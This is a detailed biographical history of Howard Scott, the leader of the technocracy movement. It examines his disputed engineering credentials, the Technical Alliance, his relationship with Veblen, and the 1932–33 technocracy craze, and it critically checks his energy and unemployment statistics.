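# Howard Scott, founder and leader of Technocracy Incorporated

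## Scott's origins, early jobs and claimed credentials, 1890–1918

Howard Scott (1890–1970) was the American founder and leader of Technocracy Inc., an organisation that wanted engineers and other technical experts to run the economy of North America. He argued that machines were permanently destroying wage work, and that a society which measured its output in energy instead of money could give everyone a high income for little labour. For a few months in the winter of 1932–33, near the bottom of the Great Depression, he was one of the most talked-about men in the United States. A newspaper inquiry into his past then damaged his claim to be a qualified engineer, but he continued to lead his followers until his death.

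Writers disagree about how much Scott mattered. Adair (1970), in *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, found that the movement had no discernible social or political effect on wider society. Warren, in the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy Movement*, calls Scott's scheme impractical but thinks the technocrats got people talking about machines and inequality, and probably made a larger federal role in the economy easier to accept. Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, credits Scott with popularising the belief that a piece of engineering can solve a social problem better than laws or persuasion can.

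### Three terms

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs because machines do the work with fewer people. The technocrats liked dramatic examples. A mocking profile in Time on 26 December 1932 repeated their claim that a new machine made 442 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. They also compared the work of machines and people in units of energy. They took a man's eight-hour day as 1.5 million foot-pounds of work (one foot-pound lifts a pound by a foot). One horsepower running for eight hours delivers about 15.8 million foot-pounds, the day's work of ten or eleven men. By this measure, the billion horsepower they credited to American industry came to the labour of ten billion men.

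The sum is right, but it counts muscle power, not jobs. A machine can have enormous capacity without putting anybody out of work. According to figures Scott gave late in life in *History and Purpose of Technocracy* (1965), about 93 percent of American horsepower was in motor vehicles.

"Price system" was the technocrats' name for any economy that distributes goods through money, prices and debt. Most people in such an economy can buy things only because they earn wages, so a worker replaced by a machine also loses the means to buy what it makes. Scott concluded that the system could not survive mechanization. In 1964 he insisted that the phrase was "Technocracy's term and not Veblen's", meaning Thorstein Veblen, the economist who wrote *The Engineers and the Price System*. But Adair found the phrase in Veblen's early work, from before Veblen had met any of the future technocrats.

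Scott used "technocracy" to mean a society in which technical experts would run production and distribution. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) printed a definition under his name, "government by science", that did not suggest a dictatorship by technicians. He did not claim to have been the first to use the word. The writer W. H. Smyth had used it in a series of articles in 1919 and later said that he had coined it. Scott replied that his group had traced it to five other people, the earliest in 1882.

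### Who the witnesses are

Scott's fullest account of his career is in two letters, thousands of words long in total, that he wrote in May and November 1964 to J. Kaye Faulkner, an economist working on a dissertation about technocracy. Scott names his secretary of 1920, gives street addresses, and mentions a drafting table from 1918 that he still owned. Faulkner had asked about the influences on the movement and on "yourself in particular", yet the letters contain nothing about Scott's birth, his schooling or any job before 1918. They are useful for names and addresses, but Scott argues his own case about who thought of what first, as the "price system" claim shows. The dates also need checking, since he placed a Chicago meeting of June 1933 before his break with Columbia University, which had happened that January.

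The press of 1932 was hostile to Scott but close to the events. Time ridiculed him, though it was careful to mark which stories his friends said they only "have heard".

Two people who knew Scott described him in memoirs. Ralph Chaplin, a poet and editor in the radical union the Industrial Workers of the World, met him in 1919 and wrote about him in *Wobbly* (1948). Scott denied most of Chaplin's description and pointed out that the book did not mention the glowing foreword Chaplin had written for one of Scott's pamphlets. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, a friend of Scott's, wrote about him in *Blackberry Winter* (1972). Neither knew Scott before 1918, so they could only repeat what he or others had told them about his youth.

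Henry Elsner's *The Technocrats* (1967) grew out of a Michigan dissertation, and Adair thought Elsner perhaps the best-informed student of the movement. Adair's master's thesis relies on Elsner for the early years and takes up Scott's story only around 1919. Later accounts of Scott's early life usually trace back to William Akin's *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977). One of them is Kevin Baker's 2000 *American Heritage* essay, *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*.

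### Birth, schooling and the stories

Reference works now say that Scott was born in Virginia on 1 April 1890. In 1932, Time listed the Virginia birth among the things people "have heard", in the same sentence as claims that his father had made money in Constantinople, that Scott had "built the Manchurian Railroad", and that he had reached the United States by jumping off a liner and swimming ashore. Nothing supports the other three claims. The Virginia birth is a much more ordinary claim and may well be true, but a birth certificate or census entry would be better evidence than all the later repetitions.

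The origin of Scott's supposed doctorate is less clear. Several members of the Technical Alliance, the research group he directed in New York after the war, believed that he was a doctor of science from the Technische Hochschule at Charlottenburg, a technical university in Berlin. Time named three of them, the writer Stuart Chase, the architect Frederick Ackerman and the engineer Bassett Jones, and said flatly that they were wrong. It did not say who had told them. Scott is the most likely source, though he may only have failed to correct the mistake. Technocracy Wiki, a fan site and a weak source, describes the claimed degree as a doctorate from the University of Berlin, which was a separate institution. Its editors, who have no wish to discredit Scott, concede that the stories of the doctorate and of study in Europe proved false or never found support.

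Scott claimed a European education. According to American Heritage, Akin concluded that Scott seems to have had little formal education of any kind.

Of the stories about Scott's past, the football story comes closest to his own words. Time reported it as something he had told cronies in Greenwich Village, then New York's bohemian quarter. In the story, he was at Notre Dame, where the coach had a grudge against him and kept him on the bench. With a minute left in the biggest game of the year, the coach sent him in. He carried the ball ten times for 80 yards, scored, and then took off his sweater to show the medals he had won playing football in England, Turkey and Germany. This is a barroom yarn that he can hardly have expected anyone to believe, and critics who count it among his false credentials are taking it a little too seriously.

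Still, the yarn suggests where the other stories might have come from. Mead was fond of Scott and called him very honest. She also wrote of "the very vividness of his accounts of people he had never met", and of dams he had not built, and thought that events he had imagined became real to his listeners. Since both a friend and a hostile magazine said that Scott made things up, he probably did. This does not show that he started any particular rumour, and someone else could have added the Manchurian railway.

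Scott claimed in earnest to be an engineer, and he never gave up the claim. In a speech of about 1937, which Johnston quotes, he was still describing how "we of the engineering profession" approach a problem. By then the press had been examining his past for more than four years.

### Muscle Shoals, 1918

The earliest of Scott's jobs that any source dates was at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The United States needed nitrates for munitions when it entered the First World War, and President Wilson approved two nitrate plants and a dam there. According to Business Alabama's *Historic Alabama* (2025), the construction site grew to include 1,700 temporary buildings and 236 permanent ones, and the second plant was under construction by March 1918.

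*Time*, citing testimony that it said was in the *Congressional Record*, reported that Scott was working in a gang that poured cement in 1918 when his superintendent accused him of wartime sabotage. Little apparently came of the accusation, because Scott kept drifting around the construction camps and then persuaded the chief engineer of the Air Nitrates Corporation that he could build an efficient electric carbide furnace. Such a furnace would have been useful to Air Nitrates, a subsidiary of American Cyanamid. American Cyanamid's process began by heating lime and coke in electric furnaces to make calcium carbide, which then took up nitrogen from the air. Further steps turned the product into ammonia and nitrates. According to *Time*, Scott dawdled for months and the company dropped him for producing nothing. Scott later said he had been "chief technician" of the whole project.

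Akin's version, again as reported by American Heritage, ends instead with a postwar government investigation that charged Scott with "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship". Technocracy Wiki says that he lost his job on much the same grounds after six months. The charge of shoddy workmanship does not fit well with the claim that he was dismissed for producing nothing, unless it refers to the earlier cement work. The phrase may also have described the project as a whole. After the war Congress wanted to know why the government had spent close to $100 million on two plants that now stood idle, and "gross waste" seems to fit that spending better than one man's furnace. This is a guess, and only the original text could confirm it.

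That text has not been found. The *Congressional Record* mainly prints floor debates, while committee testimony appears in separate volumes, so *Time*'s reference may be imprecise, or a member may have read the testimony into the *Record* later. The most likely place to find it is in the work of the House committee on war spending under William J. Graham of Illinois, whose members inspected the plants. Graham (1920), in *Nitrates. War expenditures, ordnance, report to accompany H. Res. 563*, asked the House to take up a full report on nitrates and nitrate plants. The Online Books Page's *More about United States. Congress. House. Select committee on expenditures* lists the committee's printed hearings, with scanned copies. Until someone finds Scott's name in those volumes or in the *Record*, the details of the episode remain secondhand, from people who did not think well of him.

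Scott's dates are also hard to reconcile. He wrote that "we" opened a first office in New York, at 107 Waverly Place, in July 1918, and that he met Veblen at Columbia University's Faculty Club early that autumn. These dates leave very little time for a stint in the cement gang followed by months on a furnace. Either he began in Alabama by the very start of 1918, or other people opened the office, or he remembered it as older than it was. The last seems the most likely, given how imprecise his dates are elsewhere. His followers' dates are no more reliable. The preface to Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott* (1989) dates the Technical Alliance's first pamphlet to 1918, while Scott said 1919.

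### How much engineering he knew

People who discussed technical matters with Scott formed very different opinions of him. The harshest came from Guido Marx, an engineer from California whom Veblen had invited to lecture in New York, and who interviewed Scott around 1920. "I could not believe he was a trained technician," Marx recalled, in a passage Adair quotes from Joseph Dorfman's biography of Veblen. He found Scott's use of technical terms highly inaccurate and his thinking short on logic. Scott's main idea at the time was a survey of industry that would have needed the staff of a census bureau. Marx decided to have as little to do with him as possible, and told Veblen to do the same. Dorfman's book first came out in 1934, after the newspaper coverage of Scott, so hindsight may have made Marx's recollection harsher. But Marx had the training to judge Scott's technical knowledge, and was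 assessing him as a possible colleague.

M. King Hubbert, the geophysicist who later introduced the idea of "peak oil", came to nearly the opposite view and considered Scott extremely knowledgeable in physics. Hubbert was not easily impressed. Ingebritsen and Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, describe him at twenty-two taking apart a report by some of the most respected geologists in the country, and later complaining that geology students knew too little physics. But he was in his late twenties and just starting his career when he met Scott, and he was a partisan, because he went on to found Technocracy Inc. with him. By the end of the 1930s he had decided that the technical side of the organisation "simply wasn't going anywhere", though he could have believed this without thinking any less of Scott's physics.

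Mead wrote that Scott had completed only the ninth grade and had extraordinary foresight about the electronic revolution, but that he had never mastered the intermediate steps, which she counted among his great handicaps. She was no judge of physics, but her description is plausible for a self-taught man, who could read widely about energy and talk about it well enough to hold a physicist's attention, yet still misuse the vocabulary or fail to deliver a furnace. Johnston, who calls Scott an "autodidact engineer", likewise finds that his fluency with industrial data impressed established scientists and engineers.

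The letters of 1964 contain a small example of the missing steps. Scott wrote that modern equipment, run at three quarters of capacity or more, could pay off its whole debt in 5¼ weeks, so the capital could be reinvested 964 times in a century. A century has about 5,218 weeks, so the answer should be 994. The error is trivial, though he repeated it as "around 960" six months later. More importantly, he never explained why anyone would want to replace a machine every five weeks, or where the goods would go.

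Little is established about Scott's life before 1919. He worked at Muscle Shoals during the war, as he boasted and both his critics and admirers agreed, but the evidence points to jobs well below "chief technician". He was in New York by 1919 at the latest. There is no good evidence that he held a degree. If Mead was right about the ninth grade, Scott left school at about fifteen, around 1905. Any school, employer or address for the thirteen years between then and the cement gang is known only from people's stories.

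## Greenwich Village and the Technical Alliance, 1918–1931

By the end of the First World War Scott was living in Greenwich Village and talking about machines to anyone who would listen. He was a large, rangy man, and Akin, as quoted by American Heritage, noted his liking for a broad-brimmed hat. Biographical sketches say he supported himself with the Duron Chemical Company, a small maker of paint and floor polish in Pompton Lakes, New Jersey, and that he delivered the polish himself and showed customers how to use it. It is unclear when he started the business, and he did not mention it in his 1964 letters. His friend Margaret Mead probably met him after she came to New York in 1920 to study at Barnard College.

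The most vivid description of Scott's rooms comes from Ralph Chaplin of the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), who visited in September 1919, by Scott's reckoning. Chaplin remembered Scott talking plausibly about teardrop-shaped cars, flying-wing aeroplanes and technological unemployment, while Chaplin stared at "an appalling phallic watercolor painting" on an easel among the blueprints. Scott replied in 1964 that he had never owned a painting, "phallic or otherwise", and would not have mixed one up with mathematical charts, but he did not dispute the talk of cars and aeroplanes.

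Chaplin and Scott also disagreed about the main subject of the evening. Chaplin recalled a long discussion of Thorstein Veblen's "soviet" of engineers and of an industrial encyclopedia that IWW men had planned in jail. Scott said these topics took up a few minutes. Veblen's article on the soviet did not appear until 1 November 1919, so either the visit was later than Scott thought, or people were discussing the idea before the article appeared, or Chaplin, writing in 1948, combined several conversations.

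### Veblen's soviet of technicians

Veblen was already famous when Scott met him. According to Bartley's *Intellect Surveilled* (1996), Veblen left a wartime government post in Washington, passed up another at $4,800 a year, and moved to New York in the autumn of 1918 for a $2,500 job at *The Dial*, a magazine of politics and ideas. This fits Scott's story of meeting him early that autumn. Scott said the magazine's advertising manager was one of the people who introduced them. A series of dinners followed, to which Veblen brought economists and sociologists and Scott brought scientists and engineers.

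In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), a collection of his *Dial* articles, Veblen argued that modern industry had become one interlocking system that engineers understood but did not control. In his view, the businessmen who controlled it profited by holding down output to keep prices up. The technicians were few, but nothing could run without them, so they could force the absentee owners out by stopping work together. A council of technicians, which he called a "soviet", could then plan production for the whole country.

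Veblen thought this was a long way off. As Adair explains, he set two conditions for any such move. The technicians would first have to run a large campaign of inquiry and publicity, so that ordinary people understood what was at stake, and they would have to reach a common understanding with the workers in transport and the basic industries. Veblen ended by assuring the guardians of the existing order that they had nothing to worry about "just yet".

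### Who influenced whom

In 1964 Scott said that he had influenced Veblen more than Veblen had influenced him. He said that he had never read Veblen before they met, that his own group introduced Veblen's circle to the idea of explaining society through technology and energy, and that the last *Dial* articles were a result. Leon Ardzrooni, Veblen's colleague at the New School for Social Research, had a personal interest in the question, as Scott did, and gave nearly the opposite account in 1934. He credited Veblen with the plan to gather engineers, economists and accountants as the nucleus of a soviet, with the New School as their headquarters.

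Nobody can now check what Scott had read by 1918, but his claim to have originated the phrase "price system" is wrong. Veblen's *An Inquiry into the Nature of Peace*, published in 1917, has a last chapter called "Peace and the Price System". Adair also found that Veblen had used the phrase first, but gave no references because he thought the question too dull for anyone to pursue.

Scott was also unreliable about what he owed to Henry Gantt, a management engineer. In December 1916 Gantt had founded the New Machine, a group that announced it would seek political as well as economic power for engineers. It was short-lived, but it was founded almost two years before Scott and Veblen met. In 1964 Scott named Gantt among the efficiency experts for whom "we never had any use", but in a 1921 newspaper interview he had cited Gantt's estimate of industrial waste as proof of his own case.

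Scott is more convincing when he says that he disagreed with Veblen. He told Faulkner that he had objected to the soviet because social change in North America would not resemble change anywhere else. The 1921 interview, given long before he had a movement to defend, shows two other differences. Scott said it made no difference whether the public knew about the engineers' plans, whereas Veblen thought public understanding was a precondition. Scott also dismissed ownership as "a myth", while Veblen wanted to abolish absentee ownership and spent much of his book attacking it.

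Scott's account of how he and Veblen drifted apart is less convincing. He said that his ideas were so revolutionary that they frightened the group around Veblen in 1919. But in the autumn of 1920 Veblen and Ardzrooni were teaching a New School course on "The Productive Use of Resources" in which Scott took part. Veblen was not especially timid, either. Bartley found that in 1918 he had signed a public appeal for the defence of the IWW's indicted leaders, and that by the end of 1919 federal agents were investigating an informer's invented claim that he would be America's Lenin.

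Adair seems right that the Technical Alliance got its first impetus and many of its ideas from Veblen. Scott may well have added the emphasis on energy, but the main evidence for how early he did so is his own account.

### The word "technocracy"

William H. Smyth, a California engineer, has a better claim to the word "technocracy" than Scott. Smyth used it in the title of an article in the March 1919 issue of *Industrial Management*. In a December 1932 letter to *The Nation*, he claimed to have coined it, and Adair saw no reason to doubt him. Scott's group found earlier users of the word, which weakens Smyth's claim but does not support Scott's.

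Scott said that his group coined the word "technocracy" independently, by analogy with "democracy", "autocracy" and "plutocracy", and learned of Smyth's articles only several years later. This is possible, since anyone who knows the Greek roots could combine them. But Scott did not use the word in his 1921 interview, where it would have been useful, and Adair could not establish when the group adopted it. The two men also meant different things by it. Smyth wanted science to organise the nation's resources to carry out the will of the people, through what he called industrial democracy, while Scott thought the will of the people was irrelevant to technical questions.

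### The Technical Alliance

The sources date the founding of Scott's organisation to 1918, 1919 or 1920. The first two dates are attached to its first pamphlet. Scott gave 1920 in a December 1932 article that Technocracy Inc. later reprinted, and *Time* gave the same year. The *New York World* reported on 20 February 1921 that the Alliance "has just been formed" and that Scott had been working on the project for several years. Most likely, Scott was collecting data and drawing charts from about 1918, and a named organisation with an office and clients followed in 1920. Adair puts its formation in the autumn of that year.

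The Alliance declared in its prospectus that the industrial problem was mainly one of engineering. It argued that technicians should therefore pool their knowledge and use it to serve the people, so "that industry may be released from arbitrary rule". It wanted to recruit everyone essential to production, from engineers and architects to doctors, foresters and accountants. It had no stated political programme.

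The prospectus also named a temporary organising committee of seventeen, with Scott as chief engineer and the architect Sullivan W. Jones as secretary. The most famous members were Veblen and Charles Steinmetz, an electrical engineer at General Electric. The physicist Richard Tolman and the chemist Carl Alsberg both ran government laboratories. The forester Benton MacKaye later conceived the Appalachian Trail, and the statistician Leland Olds later became a leading federal power regulator. The rest were the accountant Stuart Chase, the architects Frederick Ackerman and Robert Kohn, the housing expert Charles Whitaker, the educator Alice Barrows Fernandez, the electrical engineers Bassett Jones and L. K. Comstock, and two doctors, Allen Carpenter and John Carol Vaughan.

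Scott was unknown, and he may not have assembled the impressive committee listed in the prospectus. Ardzrooni sent a copy to the engineer Guido Marx, telling him he had learned that nobody had consulted most of the men on the list or told them of any meeting. He said Veblen had given the organisers "a calling down" for using his name without asking. Ardzrooni was close enough to Veblen to know this at first hand, but his claim about the others was hearsay.

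Some of the seventeen certainly took part. According to Scott, Chase and MacKaye worked in the office. In 1932 *Time* counted Chase, Ackerman and Bassett Jones among the surviving members, and any of them could have objected. For Tolman, Alsberg and several others, the only evidence is the list and the admiring biographies that Scott supplied in 1964. The prospectus is poor evidence of membership, though it is good evidence of whom Scott wanted to be associated with.

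In early 1920, by Scott's account, the Alliance took a whole floor at 23 West 35th Street, which the *World* reporter thought "very modest". Its largest and best-paid job was for the railway brotherhoods, the train crews' unions, which were then campaigning for the Plumb Plan to bring the railways into public ownership. Chase led the research with a railway engineer whom Scott called Otto Byers, and Scott said the results reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Adair lists a major study of industrial waste, surveys of coal, milk distribution and luxuries, and a study of the lumber industry for the IWW. Scott said he still had two long blueprints that the Alliance had also made for the IWW, tracing more than three thousand corporations tied to the five big meatpackers.

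By March 1921 an executive committee was trying to reorganise the Alliance. On 16 May it reported that it had asked Scott for a detailed account of the finances and for the books, which he kept. He refused to hand them over, and the Alliance effectively ended. Chaotic bookkeeping would explain his refusal as well as theft would, but the Alliance had taken money from paying clients, and his colleagues were entitled to ask for an account of it. Scott's letters of 1964 describe the Alliance's staff, premises and press coverage at length but never mention how it ended.

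### Employee or contractor of the IWW?

Chaplin wrote that Scott came to Chicago to direct the IWW's short-lived research department. Adair, relying on Elsner, also says Scott briefly directed a bureau of industrial research for the union, until his patron Chaplin went to prison in 1921. Scott denied that he had ever belonged to the IWW or gone to Chicago to direct anything. He said the union was "merely" a client that paid the Alliance for research.

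These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Alliance survived until May 1921, so the IWW research must have overlapped with it, and the union could easily have given the title of research director to the head of the firm it had hired. If the historians' accounts go back to Chaplin, they may add little independent support for his. Scott, however, overstated his denials. In May 1964 he described the Alliance's paid work for two sets of unions, but in November he insisted that neither the Alliance nor its original members had ever been associated with any labour organisation. He probably did direct research for the IWW, but as a contractor rather than a member. The only evidence on whether he did any of it in Chicago is two men's conflicting accounts.

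Scott also published two articles in the union's magazine, *One Big Union Monthly*: "The Scourge of Politics in a Land of Manna" in September 1920 and "Political Schemes in Industry" in October. He said he had written them earlier, around the time of President Wilson's Fourteen Points, the American peace terms of January 1918. The first article lists the Points, so he wrote it after they appeared, but the list doesn't show how soon after. According to Scott, the IWW wanted something in print to justify its spending on research, and the Alliance offered articles it already had.

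The articles reject politics as a way of running industry. Technocracy Inc. reprinted them with Scott's letters in a 1965 pamphlet, whose preface calls it ironic that they repudiated the political aims of the magazine that published them. This is less ironic than the preface suggests, because the IWW itself distrusted parties and elections and wanted workers to take over industry through their unions. The magazine's readers could have agreed with much of an attack on politicians, but they would have had more trouble with Scott's alternative, which put technicians in charge.

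### What Scott believed in 1921

The *World* interview is the best evidence of Scott's views before the Depression, because a reporter took them down at the time. Scott said that America had the resources, skill, equipment and labour for immediate prosperity, and lacked only intelligent direction. He blamed waste, by which he meant idleness, duplicated effort and the needless exhaustion of natural resources. He wanted technicians to survey the whole country, find the waste and design a coordinated system of production and distribution.

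Scott claimed that this would bring enormous gains. Gantt had estimated that industry gave at most 20 percent of the service it was capable of, which would mean that output could rise fivefold. Scott thought the figure was much lower, since many industries existed only to serve other businesses. The reporter understood him to mean that national wealth could increase tenfold, which would require industry to be running at 10 percent of its capacity. Scott offered no measurement to support that figure.

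When the reporter asked whether he would have to change human nature first, Scott told a story about streetcars. Passengers kept riding on the open platforms despite signs, ordinances and policemen, until engineers built cars without platforms. Scott proposed to deal with theft the same way, by producing so much that nobody would need to steal.

The story helps explain why Johnston associates Scott with the engineering fix. But the streetcar engineers had a narrow problem, and somebody with the authority to order new streetcars had already decided what they were for. The people running an economy have to choose among many purposes. Scott answered that engineers agree on facts and are "no more radical than a yardstick", but agreement on facts does not settle how much steel should go into houses and how much into cars. Adair considered it the fundamental failure of technocratic thought that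 its followers hardly asked what the knowledge was for.

The interview does not include Scott's later proposal to measure the economy in energy or his later claim that machines were permanently destroying jobs. In it, he treated idleness as a waste to eliminate. He may already have held the later views without mentioning them, and Chaplin remembered hearing about technological unemployment in 1919. But Chaplin was writing after the phrase had become famous, and may have inserted it into his account of an earlier conversation.

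### The 1920s

After 1921 Scott had no organisation, but he kept promoting his ideas. Elsner, quoted by Adair, describes him as a familiar figure in the Village, "haranguing all who would listen" about the energy basis of civilisation and the need to measure production and distribution in units of energy. So if the energy theory was not yet central in the February 1921 interview, it became so during these years.

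Scott said his ideas about energy came mainly from J. Willard Gibbs, the American founder of much of modern thermodynamics. He said he had worked out most of them before 1927, when he came across *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* by the British chemist Frederick Soddy, who also wanted to base economics on energy. Scott thought Soddy's book started well but got lost in money and values shortly after page 100. He dated a new calendar to 1921–22 and a scheme for transmitting direct current at 1.5 million volts to 1923. The only evidence for these dates is Scott's own account.

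Others found a larger audience for similar ideas. Chase published *The Tragedy of Waste* in 1925, and Time noted in 1932 that Chase and Veblen had been citing such statistics for years before Scott became fashionable. Veblen died in August 1929, shortly before the stock market crash. Scott was still an obscure talker with a floor-polish business when Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering, gave him a room at Columbia around the end of 1930 and told him to put his ideas on record.

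## Fame, exposure and the break with Columbia, 1932–33

Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed Columbia's department of industrial engineering, gave Scott a respectable base, which he had lacked since the Technical Alliance broke up. Bassett Jones and Frederick Ackerman, both from the Alliance, came back to work with him, and M. King Hubbert joined them. They worked on the Energy Survey of North America. According to Time, the survey would produce a chart for each of 3,000 commodities, showing the energy spent on it, the men employed, their hours and the volume produced in every year since 1830.

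A relief committee for architects set aside $100,000 for the work, and about two dozen unemployed draftsmen drew the charts. Adair dates the survey's arrival at Columbia to April 1930, several months earlier than Time's account implies. The drawing probably began in earnest much later, because the draftsmen had finished only about 150 charts by the summer of 1932. By then Scott, Rautenstrauch and their associates had formed the Committee on Technocracy, which spoke for the project.

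### From a lecture to a craze

Scott presented early findings to the American Statistical Association in New York on 15 June 1932. The *New York Times* reported on the survey on 6 August, saying that unemployment would keep rising until the industrial system collapsed, and that charts completed through 1920 had pointed to a depression starting in 1930. The second claim reached the public almost three years after the crash, so it was not much of a forecast. On 11 August a *Times* editorial mildly suggested that Scott was going a little beyond his competence as a scientist when he predicted inevitable doom. *The Nation* was more favourable, and in September it called the technocrats' report the first step toward "a genuine revolutionary philosophy for America".

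Scott was also popular at dinner parties. Frank Vanderlip, a prominent banker, took an interest in him and introduced him to other rich men. Articles followed in *New Outlook* and *The Living Age*, and in December technocracy was suddenly a subject of sermons, radio comedians' jokes and street-corner conversation. The Angelus Press in California reported selling 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks. The journalist Bruce Bliven joked that new books on technocracy were appearing once a day, or twice on busy days, and that Scott repudiated nearly all of them.

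Much of the publicity had little to do with the survey. Time reported a technocracy dance at a Manhattan ballroom, a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale" at a shop in Monrovia, California, and a newsreel advertised with the question "Will it make you a $20,000-a-year man?" The cover of The Technocrats Magazine presented a choice between thirty million unemployed in 1933 and $20,000 a year for every family. Scott complained in January that his own group had published fewer than 14,000 words, which would mean that other people wrote nearly everything the public read about technocracy that winter.

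### Machines, wages and debt

Scott's fullest statement from these months is "Technocracy Speaks", his December article for *The Living Age*, which Technocracy Inc. later reprinted. In it he assumed that the workings of a society can be measured, and that energy is the thing to measure. He defined social change as a change in the energy a society converts per person. By this definition there had been almost no social change before about 1800, when Americans each used at most 2,000 kilocalories a day from sources outside their own bodies. By 1929 they used more than 150,000.

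Scott held stubbornly to this odd definition of social change. James Withrow, the head of chemical engineering at Ohio State University, heard a sociologist question him about it. Scott answered that neither Martin Luther nor Jesus had contributed anything to revolutionising human thought, as far as world development was concerned.

Scott argued that if firms everywhere install machines that make more with fewer hours of labour, total wages shrink while the capacity to produce goods keeps growing. Goods then go unsold, production falls, and more people lose their jobs. Borrowing can cover the gap for a while, but every loan is a further claim on future production. Scott put the country's total debt at more than $218 billion and thought the system could not carry it.

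In January he added that this would result "not in technological unemployment, but in a reduction of total employment". He apparently meant that displaced workers would not move to other jobs, as economists expected, because there would be less work overall. *Harper's* published the argument that month in "Technology Smashes the Price System", an article prepared under his supervision. It warned that Americans faced both an opportunity and a disaster, and could not escape either.

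The argument turns on whether total hours of work really fall. Total hours are output multiplied by the hours needed for each unit, so they fall only if output grows more slowly than labour per unit shrinks. The technocrats had good evidence that labour per unit was shrinking. By their figures a car took 1,291 man-hours to build in 1904 and 92 in 1929. But their figures for steel undermine the rest of the argument. The industry used 600 million man-hours to make 11 million tons in 1900, and 770 million to make 58 million tons in 1929. Hours per ton fell by about three quarters, yet output rose more than fivefold, so the industry needed 28 percent more labour than before. (The technocrats also gave the 1900 figure as 70 hours a ton, when their own totals make it 55.)

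The Technocrats claimed that employment in the whole country had peaked in 1918, eleven years before production did. *Soundness Doubted* (1933), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, gave the standard reply that occupations outside manufacturing had absorbed 550,000 displaced factory workers and taken on another 500,000. This is a good answer for the years before the slump, but it was less comforting in the winter of 1932–33, when workers who lost factory jobs could not find work elsewhere. Scott's readers could see this unemployment for themselves, though a collapse in spending can cause it without any new machines.

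### Ten billion men

The technocrats' most famous number came from their claim that American industry's engines could match the labour of ten billion men. The figure assumes that one horsepower equals the labour of 10.6 men.

In "Technocracy Speaks" Scott said this would be true if the engines ran at full capacity, but his other figures show that they must have been idle or running well below capacity most of the time. This is unsurprising because most of the horsepower was in motor vehicles. A billion horsepower running day and night for a year would deliver about 22,000 trillion British thermal units of work (one unit is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit). Scott put the country's entire energy use in 1929 at about 27,000 trillion units, but some of that energy heated buildings and furnaces, and engines of the time lost most of their fuel's energy as waste heat.

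Even a count of only the engines in use would not show how many jobs machines had replaced. By Scott's measure, a 50-horsepower truck does the work of 528 men, but it replaced perhaps a few carters and their horses.

The wheat and light-bulb claims have a similar weakness. The technocrats said that farmers using the methods of 1830 would have needed six million men for the 1929 wheat crop, while 4,000 men with the best equipment could have planted it. But few farmers owned the best equipment, and the six million were a hypothetical workforce rather than men who had lost their jobs. The technocrats said in the summer that the bulb machine made 540 bulbs a minute and in December that it made 442, but both times they said it replaced 10,000 men. At the lower rate it would make about 212,000 bulbs in eight hours, so it could have put 10,000 men out of work only if that many had been employed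 making about 21 bulbs each in that time.

### What engineers and economists replied

John Van Deventer, editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age*, went through the survey's figures and found many errors. Jones (2003) gives two of them in *Denouement*, a set of university lecture notes. Scott had claimed a 650-fold rise in output per worker in the iron industry, but Van Deventer found a 23-fold rise over fifty years. Scott had also claimed that a flour worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, but the real figure was 500. A 23-fold rise was still large enough to make Scott's case, but by exaggerating he gave his critics an easy way to dismiss the whole survey.

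For *What They Say About Technocracy* (1933), the *Ohio State Engineer* asked several Ohio State engineering professors for their opinions. The technocrats liked to cite brickmaking, saying that a hundred men in fewer than a dozen plants could make all the bricks the country needed. A. S. Watts, who headed ceramic engineering, agreed that machines were displacing unskilled brickworkers, but he saw little evidence that they would much affect skilled labour. He expected the need for technically trained men to stay the same or grow.

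Withrow had listened to Scott for about five minutes and thought that all of Scott's chemical engineering examples were probably wrong, but he did not think this was enough to condemn the ideas. C. A. Norman, a mechanical engineer, agreed with much of Scott's complaint. He wrote that engineers could produce far more of what people needed if the economic system did not prevent them. The professors were far from unanimous, even though the American Engineering Council had called technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated".

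Some critics attacked things the technocrats had not said. Roger Babson, a well-known business forecaster, called technocracy "bunk and nonsense" and accused the technocrats of wanting to restrict production. The Auckland Star's *Technocracy* (1933) reported from New York that Rautenstrauch denied the group had ever suggested this and called it a "fact laboratory" with nothing to sell. Economists complained, with more reason, that Scott was presenting an old subject as a discovery. A bibliography in Time's *Letters, Jan. 9, 1933* (1933) included recent books by Alvin Hansen and by Paul Douglas and Aaron Director, as well as Veblen's.

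### The *Herald Tribune* inquiry

At first, few of Scott's admirers asked about his background. Time magazine pointed out that none of the editors and tycoons he had impressed could have said for certain where he was educated or whom he had worked for. Scott discouraged such questions by insisting that only the ideas mattered. He also avoided news photographers for months, which his admirers took for modesty.

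In mid-December, professors at Ohio State who had sponsored a lecture by Scott withdrew their names because they were unsure what sort of man he was. Around the same time, the *New York Herald Tribune* published an inquiry into his past, along with an editorial assuring Wall Street that the status quo was in no danger. The inquiry and a *Time* profile on 26 December badly damaged his reputation as a distinguished engineer.

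Time also reported on the survey Scott was using to predict the collapse of the economy. The survey was mostly unfinished, which should have worried supporters at least as much as Scott's missing degree. Few draftsmen were still at work. The technocrats had charts of about fifty industries ready to show, said they had 300 more that were too significant to reveal, and still promised 3,000 eventually.

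### The Hotel Pierre

The craze continued after these disclosures. On 13 January 1933 about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists came to hear Scott speak at a dinner in the Hotel Pierre, a fashionable but bankrupt Manhattan hotel that had been sold at auction the day before. Scott used the sale as an example of financial obsolescence. Radio stations across the country carried the speech.

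In the text that his followers later reprinted, Scott discussed the growth of population and energy use, the replacement of labour by machines, and the burden of debt. He said liberals, communists and "debt merchants" were allied in defending a dying system. He predicted that 20 million Americans would be out of work within eighteen months if present trends continued.

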